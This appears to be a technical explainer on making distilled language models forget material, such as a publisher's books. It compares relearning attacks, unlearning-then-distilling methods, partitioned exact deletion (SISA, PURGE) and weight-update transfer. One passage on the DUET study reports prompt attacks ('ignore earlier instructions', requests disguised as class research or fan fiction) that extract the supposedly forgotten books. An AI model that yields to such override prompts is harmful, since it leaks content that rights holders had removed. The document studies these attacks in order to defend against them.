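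In the arithmetic setting, a 300-million-parameter model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Its training data mixed equations and short word problems with English text. In the oracle's data, more English text replaced the multiplication and division problems.

Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities on both retain and forget data, using KL divergence. One student started as the original model, which already had the unwanted ability, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly.

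For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the two students and the oracle on forget data for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic). They tried ten learning rates and took the attacker's best result at each point. The student that began as the original model recovered the ability much faster than the oracle acquired it, while the student that began from random weights learned at about the oracle's pace.

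The two-unit network from earlier shows how students can have equal outputs despite this difference. Unit A responds to the publisher's passages through an incoming weight w and passes its value on through an outgoing weight v, so the score on a passage is w·v. Both weights are 1 in the base. A student that starts from the base can match an oracle's score of 0 on every passage by lowering v to 0 and leaving w at 1. A student that starts from small random weights might end with the same scores but with w = 0.1 and v = 0.

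Relearning raises the score by gradient ascent, where the gradient is w for the outgoing weight and v for the incoming one. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the first student's outgoing weight to 1 and its score back to 1. The second student's score rises only to 0.01 after one step and passes 1 on the fifth.

A developer who trains the old phone model to imitate the unlearned teacher is therefore likely to get something like the first student. Its answers would improve, and a test of its answers alone would not distinguish it from a newly built model. More training may not solve the problem. In the language setting, the original model made a full pass over the two-billion-token corpus while learning to match the oracle, and it still relearned Korean quickly.

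Patching the old student in this way may be enough if the developer runs the model on its own computers and doesn't offer fine-tuning, because users then see only outputs. It isn't enough for a model on millions of phones, since anyone can copy its weights and train them.

### Distilling from a model that has really been unlearned

Few developers have an oracle to distill from, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers made by ordinary unlearning. They used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it processes forget text. They then distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student, a combination they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

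The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers in both settings, and some came close to a model retrained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, although even that student did better than its teacher.

The students saw all the original training text, including the Korean half. This did little harm because the teachers' predictions on it contained almost no information about Korean. MaxEnt raised the average loss on Korean text from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of about 12.45 that a model would have if it guessed evenly among the about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary. The loss on English text rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

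Unlearn-and-Distill mainly reduces the labelling needed compared with retraining on filtered data. To filter the data, a developer must decide for every document whether it belongs in the forget set. Unlearn-and-Distill requires labels only for the small sets used to unlearn the teacher, which made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. It doesn't reduce computation by a comparable amount, since the students trained for as many steps as the original models.

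### A partial restart

UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is an attempt to make the rebuild cheaper. Instead of starting from random weights, the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

N contains random numbers of the size normally used to initialize a model. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. The student is an exact copy of the teacher when α = 0 and a new random model when α and β are both 1.

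For example, if a weight is 0.5, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and the random number is 0.03, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.202. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β, and that shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) could also be effective.

In the two-unit network, shrinking by 60% lowers unit A's incoming weight from 1 to 0.4, while its outgoing weight stays at 0. Relearning then takes three steps to pass a score of 1, versus one for the undamaged copy and five for the random student. Shrinking also damages what the developer wants to keep, lowering unit B's score on an ordinary sentence from 1 to 0.16. Distillation has to raise that score again, but it does not rebuild unit A's incoming weight, because the teacher's score on the books is 0.

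Lee and colleagues distilled each damaged model until it reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had used the pretraining data once. They measured robustness on a scale where 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as good as retraining on filtered data:

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_retrained − P_unlearned)

Here P is performance on the forget task after relearning. If relearning raised accuracy to 60% in the unlearned model, 30% in the UNDO model and 20% in the retrained model, the robustness would be 0.75.

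In the language setting, robustness increased roughly linearly with computation, and even α = 0.2 improved it noticeably. In arithmetic, values of α below 0.55 helped little. With α = 0.6, repairing the model took about 35% of the original corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining while using 60 to 80% of the computation and labels for 0.01% of the data.

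That estimate is probably too low, because it counts training steps but not the computation needed to run the teacher. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes two. With a teacher of the same size, a distillation step therefore takes about a third more computation than an ordinary training step. This raises the estimate from 60 to 80% to 80 to 107%, so UNDO's strongest setting may save very little computation over retraining, although it still avoids labelling the whole corpus.

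When the student is small, running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. An 8-billion-parameter teacher needs about 16 billion operations per token, while training a 1-billion-parameter student needs about 6 billion. The developer already used this much compute per token to distill the old student, so it is reasonable for a replacement but high for a single deletion request.

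### The trial on a larger model

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They applied MaxEnt or RMU unlearning, shrank the weights with α = 0.25 and no noise, and repaired the model by distillation. These last two steps made the unlearning from both methods more resistant to relearning in both subjects.

However, accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. UNDO had clearly outperformed the other methods in the two small settings, but here some of them achieved a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance to relearning.

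The authors attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as Google used to train the model. They did not have the original corpus, so they used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and instruction data. This was too little text to repair stronger damage. The original MMLU accuracy was 0.55, and after distillation it was 0.49 with α = 0.25, 0.37 with α = 0.35, and 0.25, the level of guessing, with α = 0.6.

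This explanation is plausible, because an unfinished repair would produce a low MMLU score after distillation. But Lee and colleagues did not run a longer repair on Gemma, so it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would also take a lot of compute. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus as the small models did at α = 0.6, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. The 300-million-token run took about seven hours on one H200 GPU. At that speed, the full repair would take roughly 9,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, or six to eleven days on 64 GPUs.

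### Why a damaged teacher makes a poor student

The arithmetic experiment shows how much the teacher matters. The original model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it still solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. After MaxEnt, it solved 80% and 1.3%, so it lost more of its ability to multiply and divide while keeping more of its ability to add and subtract. The student of the RMU teacher resisted relearning less well, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the teacher's poorer balance between forgetting and retention was the reason.

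A good teacher can be hard to find because unlearning can be sensitive to the learning rate. With gradient difference and a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶, the arithmetic model still solved 83% of the multiplication and division problems. At 8 × 10⁻⁶, it solved 1.5%. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18%. A developer should therefore compare several versions of the teacher before running distillation, since testing a teacher takes far less compute than training a student.

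Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, compared teachers more directly, using questions about the Harry Potter books. Their preferred teacher is an in-context one: it forgets because of an instruction in its prompt, and its weights don't change. The method works as follows:

1. Put a short text before each question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books. The model with this text is the teacher.
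2. Record the teacher's logits for the first token of its answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.
3. Give the same question to the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction.
4. Train the student to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits.

If x is the question, c the instruction, and g_i the logit for token i, the loss is

L = Σ_{i∈K} H(g_i^student(x) − g_i^teacher(c, x))

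K is the set of 1,000 tokens. H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme logits cannot dominate the training. The student trains on 100 questions about the books and 100 unrelated ones, about 2,200 tokens in total. Training requires no answers or passages from the books, so the method is easier to share with others who hold descendants than a full forget set.

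The test model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is a pruned and distilled descendant. The next table compares students distilled from different teachers. Overlap measures how closely their answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Teacher | Overlap on the books | Overlap on other questions | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Instructed model | 4.9 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
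| Gradient ascent model | 19.5 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Gradient ascent model, for book questions only | 20.3 | 77.8 | 57.6 |
| Instructed, NPO and gradient ascent models combined | 10.3 | 58.6 | 45.4 |
| Three differently worded instructions combined | 9.8 | 81.0 | 60.1 |

The gradient ascent teacher had forgotten too much, and its student did worse on every measure than the instructed model's student. Using that teacher only for questions about the books preserved the student's answers to other questions but did not improve its forgetting. Zhong and colleagues conclude that over-unlearned models with damaged general abilities are unsuitable teachers. Combining teachers did not help either, probably because the teachers favoured different answers to the same question.

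The results depend on both the teacher's instruction and the student's training task. When the teacher was instructed to refuse every question, the student's overlap on other questions fell to 50.5, while its overlap on the books was still 25.6. When the student continued text about the books, training on questions reduced its overlap from 26.5 to 7.1. Zhong and colleagues reduced it to 1.6 by training the student on text to continue, with a matching instruction. This second kind of training is a better fit for a publisher worried about copied passages.

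The student is harder to attack with prompts than its teacher. A prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's overlap on the books from 4.5 to 37.6, but the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. Disguising questions as research for a class or for fan fiction worked better, and the student revealed the information in 35.6% of attempts. Zhong and colleagues did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, but their student starts from the original model's weights, so the oracle-matching results suggest that it could relearn quickly.

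### Correcting the teacher's output scores

A student with random starting weights receives only its teacher's outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the teacher's weights still contain the books, as long as the outputs don't reveal them. An instruction is one way to correct the outputs. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) uses two small auxiliary models instead.

One auxiliary model, p, learns from data that includes the forget set, and the other, q, learns only from the retain set. The difference between their logits estimates how the forget data changed the predictions. The method adds this difference to the logits of the large model P:

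ℓ_corrected = ℓ_P + α·(ℓ_q − ℓ_p)

Here α sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to the α in UNDO. The corrected model multiplies P's probability for each token by (q/p)^α and rescales the results to sum to 1. A token keeps its relative weight if both small models assign it the same probability, and loses most of it if only p assigns it a high probability.

Suppose the large model gives a memorized word a logit of 5 and an ordinary alternative a logit of 3. If these are the only candidates, the memorized word has a probability of 88%. The small model p gives them 4 and 2, and q gives them 1 and 2. With α = 1.5, the memorized word's logit becomes 5 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = 0.5, while the alternative stays at 3. The memorized word's probability falls to about 8%.

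A developer can run all three models together permanently, or distil their combined output into one model. Merchant and Levy distil it into the existing large model, using only the forget set. They tested both versions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, using 1-billion-parameter auxiliary models. In the next table, higher scores are better. The privacy score depends on how hard it is to tell that the forget examples were in the training data, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

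| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Oracle | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Three models together | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Distilled into the original | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The combined models matched the oracle's overall score, and distillation kept most of the gain. Models unlearned with NPO and RMU, the best competing methods that change the weights, forgot slightly more than the oracle but lost more of their usefulness.

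The results are less encouraging for a publisher. On MUSE, a benchmark that measures exact copying separately from knowledge, Divergence Decoding did only slightly better than the strongest alternatives at removing knowledge of news articles, and was less effective against verbatim copying. Merchant and Levy had more success against copying when they replaced the auxiliary models with simple counts of three-word sequences. The counts add almost no computation but failed almost entirely on TOFU.

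The formula subtracts logits token by token, so the three models should share a vocabulary. For models that don't, Merchant and Levy devised a mapping that converts each auxiliary token to text and looks for matching tokens in the large model's vocabulary. With auxiliary models from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families, the overall TOFU score fell from 0.78 to between 0.44 and 0.59.

Running three models at once also costs more. The extra computation is about 2n/N, where n is the size of each auxiliary model and N the size of the large one. For the models in this test, it is 25%. Distillation saves that expense but has a training cost of its own. Merchant and Levy calculate that it pays off once the number of tokens processed exceeds

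(3N/2n + 1)·e·d

where e is the number of passes over the forget set and d is its length in tokens. With ten passes over a million-token forget set, the threshold is 130 million tokens, which a popular service would soon reach.

Merchant and Levy tested the distilled model by sampling many answers to the same questions, and it leaked no more than the oracle. They did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Because the student was the existing model, its weights may still contain the information. Training a new student on the combined output would avoid this problem, but neither they nor Zhong and colleagues tested this.

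### An exception for recently learned material

One study found that an existing model can resist relearning after distillation, at least when it learned the material recently. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, assume that the developer still has the model's weights from before the fine-tuning that introduced the forget set. Their method, SHIFT, estimates what the oracle would predict:

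1. Move the weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning. This weakens everything the model learned in that stage.
2. Train briefly on the retain set, which restores the part that the retain data support.
3. Compare the predictions of this temporary model with those of the current model on the forget text.
4. Double the change, because the weights moved only halfway back, and use the result as the teacher's predictions.
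5. Distil these into the current model, and keep its predictions on retain text close to the original ones.
6. Repeat the process from the improved model. The standard version has four rounds, and the first uses the change without doubling it.

If fine-tuning changed the model's outputs linearly, doubling the change would give exactly the oracle's predictions. In one test on a real model, the doubled change accounted for about 80% of the gap to the oracle. It also altered predictions about unrelated authors, so the method uses the temporary model only to calculate targets and then discards it.

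On TOFU, Luong and Chen trained the model again on half of the deleted authors and tested it on the other half. On average, its forget-set measurements were within 0.008 of those of an oracle given the same training, 2.4 times closer than any competing method.

The results may differ from the Korean experiment because of how the model acquired the material. It learned TOFU's invented author biographies in one short round of fine-tuning, while Korean made up half of the original model's pretraining. The weights probably depend far less on a few invented biographies than on a whole language. A developer therefore has a reasonable alternative to a full rebuild if the old student picked up the books during a late stage of training and the weights from before that stage are still available.

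On news articles, SHIFT reduced verbatim copying from 0.579 to 0.235, close to the oracle's 0.202. But knowledge of the same articles fell only from 0.644 to 0.572, compared with 0.328 for the oracle. This may satisfy a publisher who objects only to copied text, but not someone who also wants the model to lose the facts.

SHIFT does not apply to knowledge from pretraining, because there may be no earlier weights without that knowledge. It could suit a student that started from another existing model, such as the DeepSeek students built from Qwen. The original Qwen weights are public and were not trained on the DeepSeek teacher's outputs. Luong and Chen did not test this case. The developer would need the rest of the distillation data as the retain set.

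### From these experiments to a smaller student

The Korean and arithmetic experiments removed large capabilities, not individual records, which limits what they can tell the developer of a phone model. An oracle that has never learned Korean needs a great deal of text to acquire it, so slow relearning is a clear sign that a model lacks it. But any capable model can memorize a page of a book after enough training on that page, even an oracle that never trained on the book. A test for a book would have to retrain the student on some chapters and measure its recall of others, and the gap between a patched and a rebuilt student could be much smaller.

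The other limitation is that Lee and colleagues always gave the teacher and the student the same architecture. Relearning was slow mainly because the student started with fresh weights, which should be equally true of a smaller student. Borkar and colleagues' finding that a small student memorized less than its teacher supports this expectation. But a smaller student may never reach 95% of the teacher's performance, and these experiments don't show what happens if a developer trains it longer or on different data to close the gap.

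UNDO starts the student from a copy of the teacher with shrunken weights, so it needs an adjustment when the student is a different size. The obvious substitute for that copy is the old student. The developer would apply unlearning to it, shrink its weights, and then repair it with the unlearned base as its teacher. The same idea could work for pruned and upcycled models. The table lists the options for the starting weights, and its entries on untested options are inferences from the results above.

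| Starting weights | What they may bring along | Training needed | Evidence on relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing from the base | A full distillation run | Close to the oracle's pace for students of the teacher's size |
| Old student, unchanged | Everything it has hidden but not lost | Short | Fast for Korean and arithmetic; slow for recently learned facts with SHIFT |
| Old student, unlearned and shrunk | Less as α rises | Between the two | Encouraging in small models, mixed in Gemma-2-2B; untested with a larger teacher |
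| Newly pruned or upcycled copy of the unlearned base | Whatever the base still hides | As for the old descendant | Untested; the Korean result is a warning |
| Another existing model | Whatever that model learned elsewhere | Medium | Untested |

Pruned and upcycled models need particular caution, because pruning or upcycling the unlearned base again doesn't guarantee a clean result. If the base only suppresses the books, the copy starts with the same hidden material, as the original model did in the Korean experiment. Starting from random weights avoids this problem and most subliminal transfer.

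In every case, the student's unlearning is approximate because the teacher's unlearning is approximate. A developer who has to guarantee deletion needs a student trained in partitions.

### The distillation data

The Korean experiment suggests that a developer can distil on unfiltered text if the teacher's unlearning is good. Removing known copies of the books is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and protects the student where the teacher's unlearning is incomplete. The unlearning then only has to cover the quotations and copies that the filter missed.

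This protection depends on the student learning only from the teacher's probabilities. Some distillation recipes also train the student to predict the next token of the original text, which would teach it the books directly if the data is unfiltered. Hard distillation carries a similar risk if the developer reuses texts that the old teacher generated before the unlearning, because they may contain passages from the books. The new teacher has to generate new texts instead.

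Filtering is less useful against general knowledge, which can reach a student even when the student's own data lack the subject, as Michel and colleagues showed with images. A teacher that refuses direct questions about a novel's plot might still give its characters' names unusually high probabilities in an essay about fiction. The teacher is therefore worth checking on a sample of the distillation data as well as on the forget set. If the developer has an oracle or a comparable model trained without the books, they can compare its probabilities for such names with the teacher's.

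Like the retain set, the distillation data must also cover the student's own tasks, such as summarizing messages.

### Repeating the later training

The newly distilled student lacks what the old one learned after distillation, such as how to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and write in the company's style. To repeat these training stages in their original order, the developer needs the data and settings from each one. The developer also has to search that data for the books and for answers the old teacher wrote.

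Adding the weight change from the old student's instruction tuning can't replace instruction tuning for a new student that started from random weights, because the two models' weights don't correspond. If the new student began as a shrunken copy of the old one, some correspondence probably survives. Adding the old change and testing the result would then take little compute, although long repair training could make it fail.

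If customers have fine-tuned the phone model, each company would have to repeat that training on the replacement, and some may no longer have the data. For a widely used student, all this retraining could cost more than the distillation.

The final tests should come after all of these stages. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's suppression of unwanted material, and a test on the freshly distilled student would miss that.

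## Exact deletion for students trained in partitions

To guarantee that a student retains no influence from the publisher's books, a developer must plan for deletion before training either the student or its teacher. Most such plans build on SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*.

### Splitting the data in advance

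SISA replaces one model with several, each of which learns from its own share of the data:

1. Split the training data at random into shards, so that each document belongs to only one shard.
2. Train a separate model, or part, on each shard. The parts exchange no information during training.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train the part on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each stage.
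4. Run all the parts on each query and combine their answers by averaging or by majority vote.

To delete a document, the developer restores the last checkpoint saved before training reached the document's slice, then repeats the training from there without the document. The other parts never used the document, so they stay as they are and the deletion is exact.

With 20 shards, a single deletion affects only a twentieth of the training. Slicing saves less because later stages train on more data than early ones. If the deleted document is in a random slice, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average.

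The savings shrink as deletions accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues found that they disappear once the number of requests exceeds about three times the number of shards. If 60 documents are scattered at random over 20 shards, each shard has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. A publisher's catalogue could easily contain more than 60 documents, so the developer should put all of the publisher's books in one shard from the start. Copies and quotations from other websites may still end up in other shards.

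SISA can also make the model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, it was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photos of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting every part from the same pretrained model reduced these losses to under one point in a test with ten shards, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

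### How distillation breaks the isolation

Suppose the teacher has eight parts, T₁ to T₈, and the student has four, each with its own quarter of the distillation text. In ordinary distillation, every student part learns from the average of all the teacher's predictions:

p(x) = (T₁(x) + … + T₈(x)) / 8

If the publisher's books are in the shard used to train the third teacher, T₃, retraining without them changes T₃ to T₃′. Every target then changes by (T₃′(x) − T₃(x))/8, including the targets in the first slice of every student part. Only the student's random starting weights are unaffected by the books. The developer can therefore correct the teacher by retraining one part out of eight, but has to distil the entire student again.

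### How PURGE restores it

Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, avoid this with a method called PURGE. Each student part learns only from its own teachers:

1. Divide the teachers among the student parts so that no teacher serves two of them. In the example, student part A gets teachers 1 and 2, part B gets 3 and 4, and so on.
2. Split each student part's shard into as many chunks as the part has teachers.
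3. Add one teacher per chunk. Teacher 3 alone provides the targets for part B's first chunk, and the average of teachers 3 and 4 provides them for its second.
4. Divide every chunk into slices and train the part as in SISA, with a checkpoint after each slice.

If the publisher's books are in teacher 4's data, the developer retrains teacher 4 without them and generates new targets for part B's second chunk. Part B then returns to its checkpoint from the end of the first chunk and trains from there. Parts A, C and D don't change. If the books are in teacher 3's data, part B has to start over, because teacher 3 contributed to both chunks.

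Deleting a document from the distillation text works as in ordinary SISA. If the document was also in the teacher's data, at most two student parts need retraining. The developer can reduce this to one by assigning the document to a student part that learns from the teacher trained on it.

In a simpler design, each chunk would learn from only one teacher, and the rollback would be just as short. But switching abruptly between teachers disrupts training. With 32 teachers and a single student part, accuracy on the house numbers was 7.35 points below that of a student distilled from the whole teacher. Adding the teachers gradually reduced the gap to 0.18 points.

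### Calculating the speed-up

For N student parts with c chunks each and r slices per chunk, Quan and colleagues calculate how much faster PURGE is than retraining the whole student after a deletion from one teacher's data:

speed-up = N · (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

The formula assumes that the shards are equal in size, that a deletion is equally likely to affect any teacher, and that training time is proportional to the amount of data processed. In the example, N = 4, c = 2 and r = 2, so the speed-up is 4 × 60/51, or about 4.7.

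Counting the stages directly gives the same answer. Each student part has four slices, and its four stages process one, two, three and four of them, or ten in total. Retraining the whole student means processing 40 slices. Deleting data from a part's first teacher requires repeating all four of that part's stages, which process ten slices. Deleting data from the second teacher requires repeating only the last two stages, which process 3 + 4 = 7. The average is 8.5, and 40/8.5 is about 4.7. The paper's appendix adds up the stages in the same way.

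The paper wrongly claims that the fraction multiplying N is always greater than 1. When each student part has only one teacher (c = 1), the fraction is (6r + 6)/(6r + 6), which equals 1. This small mistake doesn't affect the claim that PURGE is at least N times faster, which is still correct. As the number of chunks grows, the fraction approaches 1.5, the same limit as for slicing in SISA.

For a fixed number of teachers, using more student parts is therefore faster than using more chunks. The table gives the speed-ups for eight teachers and two slices per chunk.

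| Student parts | Teachers per part | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.4 |

### Measured speed and accuracy

Quan and colleagues measured retraining times for small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They deleted data from randomly chosen teachers 100 times in a row. With 32 teachers, the measured speed-ups closely followed the formula and reached about 32× for a student with 32 parts.

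These times exclude the teacher's own retraining, which can take longer than the student's. Suppose training the whole teacher takes ten times as much computation as training the student. Retraining one of eight teacher parts from scratch then takes 1.25 times as much computation as training the student. Adding the student's retraining brings the total to 2.25 times without PURGE and about 1.46 times with it, so PURGE makes the whole correction only about 1.5 times faster.

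The measurements also leave out the time needed to generate new targets, which Quan and colleagues consider negligible. That assumption is reasonable for small image classifiers that train on the same targets for many epochs, but not for a small language model with a large teacher. PURGE reduces this time too, since only one student part needs new targets.

PURGE students were about as accurate as SISA students that learned from the whole teacher. With 32 teachers and 32 student parts, the PURGE student scored 97.16% on MNIST and 83.09% on the house-number dataset, while the SISA student scored 97.08% and 83.44%. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, with larger ResNet-50 networks, both students scored around 26 to 27% and the teacher scored 30.5%.

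The CIFAR-100 scores are probably low because of partitioning. Dividing 50,000 training images among 32 parts leaves each part with about 16 images per class. Quan and colleagues did not compare PURGE with an ordinary, unpartitioned student, so their results show only that PURGE loses little accuracy beyond what SISA already loses.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The developer must partition both the teacher and the student before training. The phone model doesn't qualify, because it learned from a single base model that was trained on all the data. If all eight teachers start as copies of one pretrained language model, the deletion guarantee covers only what they learned afterwards, and books from the pretraining data would still influence every part.

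The teacher's own unlearning must also be exact. If the developer corrects teacher 4 with an approximate method such as NPO, PURGE identifies the right student part and checkpoint, but that part then learns from a teacher that may still contain traces of the books.

Storing the checkpoints is the easiest condition to meet. If each of the four student parts has a billion parameters at two bytes each, each part's 16 checkpoints take up about 32 gigabytes, plus the optimizer state needed to resume training. The developer also has to destroy the old checkpoints saved after the affected stage, since they may contain the books.

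The student must also remain an ensemble, which is a harder condition to meet on a phone. The phone must either run four full-size models for every token or use parts about a quarter of the size of the single model they replace. Distilling the four parts into one model would solve this, but that model would depend on all four, so the developer would have to retrain it completely after every deletion.

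The guarantee can also fail if people choose what to delete after seeing the model's outputs. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this against SISA on three image datasets. Outputs can reveal something about how SISA randomly divided the data, and deletion requests based on that information can leave the remaining records in an arrangement that a new random split would be very unlikely to produce. The models then no longer have the distribution that full retraining would give, even though none of them uses a deleted record.

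A publisher makes requests of this kind if it tests the phone model and demands the removal of only the books the model can continue. Gupta and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding noise to the published outputs, so that the outputs reveal little about the random choices made in training. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even a guarantee that covers such requests is not enough to protect deleted records. It constructs an algorithm that meets a stricter version of Gupta and colleagues' definition but still exposes deleted records in the models it releases after the deletion.

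Finally, outsiders cannot confirm from the finished weights that the developer followed the deletion procedure, so they have to trust the developer or inspect the training process. "Verified" in the PURGE paper's title describes the procedure, not the finished weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on different data can produce the same weights, and they suggest that regulators could audit the code. For a partitioned student, an auditor would also need the record of which documents and teachers each part used.

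### Language models and looser conditions

Quan and colleagues leave testing PURGE on language models to future work, and nobody appears to have done it yet. Other methods relax some of PURGE's conditions, but nobody has published a test of any of them on a distilled language model.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S³T, a method that avoids retraining after most deletions. S³T trains LoRA add-ons in different layers on successive slices of the data. When data must be deleted, the developer switches off the add-ons that depend on the affected slice and keeps the earlier ones running. To limit how many add-ons a deletion disables, the developer trains several versions with the slices in different orders. If the deleted data is in slice 1, a version trained in the order 1, 2, 3,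 4 loses all its add-ons, but one trained in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 loses only the last.

S³T did little harm to language models' performance. After instruction tuning, Llama 2 7B scored 43.6% on MMLU with S³T and 43.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% and 51.8%, respectively. But Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested deletions only on image classifiers, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A partitioned student could in principle use separate add-ons for different teachers.

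*Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) uses no partitions or ensembles. During training, the developer records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete data, the developer returns to a checkpoint saved before the data was first used and repeats the rest of the training exactly, with a blank in place of each deleted example. The paper tests this on Pythia 2.8B by deleting a random 5% of the training examples. All 2.78 billion parameters matched those from a separate training run with the same blanks.

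Replay requires these records from the original training, as well as the same software and type of hardware. It may also save little time. If 99 deleted documents are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the first appears on average after 1% of the training, so the developer has to repeat about 99%. Replay could provide an exactly unlearned teacher for a student, but that teacher's predictions could change on any text, so the developer would still have to distil the whole student again.

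*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the isolation between parts. A part retrained after a deletion also learns from the outputs of parts that the deletion did not affect. The developer records which part taught which. If part A taught part B and B later taught part C, the developer must retrain all three after a deletion from A's data.

Their guarantee is weaker than exact unlearning as defined earlier. No deleted record contributes to the retraining, but a part that has learned from its neighbours does not have the same distribution as one retrained alone. The method also uses all the data, including records later deleted, to group records into shards.

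The experiments cover small image and text models but no Transformers. After S K and colleagues deleted all the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, their model still labelled 12.3% of cats correctly, and a model trained with ordinary SISA labelled 18.6% correctly. Some cat pictures may have remained in use, because a classifier never trained on examples labelled "cat" should almost never predict that label.

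The rule of following each model's teachers is sound despite these doubts, and it also applies to descendants that weren't trained in partitions. If the phone model generated training text for a later model, exact deletion from the base model's data requires retraining the base model, the phone model and the later model, in that order.

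## Moving the weight update across by aligning activations

Rerunning unlearning and rebuilding a student both discard the update δ. Alignment methods are meant to reuse it. They fit a map between the base's activations and the descendant's, then use it to convert δ into an update for the descendant's weights. If ordinary text is enough to fit the map, a company that holds a descendant could apply the unlearning to it without receiving the publisher's books.

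The approach assumes that two models can organize the same inputs in similar ways even if their individual activations don't match. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two image models with the same architecture but different training data. Images that produced similar activations in one model usually did so in the other, but corresponding entries of the two models' activation vectors were almost unrelated. Rotating one model's vectors to fit the other's made the two sets point in much more similar directions.

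### How THESEUS rewrites an update

The best-documented method is THESEUS, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*. They use it to move task vectors, but the formula accepts any matrix of weight changes, so δ can take the task vector's place. The developer repeats these steps for each pair of matching layers:

1. Run the same calibration texts through the original base and the descendant. For each token, record the vector that enters the layer and the vector that leaves it. The entering vectors form the rows of a matrix X_b for the base and X_d for the descendant. The leaving vectors form Y_b and Y_d.
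2. Calculate the cross-covariances C_in = X_bᵀX_d and C_out = Y_bᵀY_d. An entry of C_in is large if one particular activation in the base and one in the descendant tend to be high on the same tokens.
3. Split each cross-covariance by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation: C = UΣVᵀ. Drop the stretches and keep T = UVᵀ.
4. Calculate the descendant's update, δ_d = T_outᵀ · δ · T_in.
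5. Add s·δ_d to the descendant's weights, where s is a scale as before.

Step 3 solves an orthogonal Procrustes problem. It finds the map T that minimizes ‖X_bT − X_d‖² among all maps that preserve lengths and angles (TTᵀ = I). The developer can add up the cross-covariances batch by batch without storing the activations. For widths of 4,096 and 2,048, each cross-covariance matrix has about 8.4 million entries, however much text the developer uses.

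The restriction to length-preserving maps matters. When Rinaldi and colleagues dropped it and solved the matching problem by ordinary least squares, using one batch of 32 images, a target model's average accuracy fell by 16.38 percentage points because the solution greatly enlarged directions that the images barely covered.

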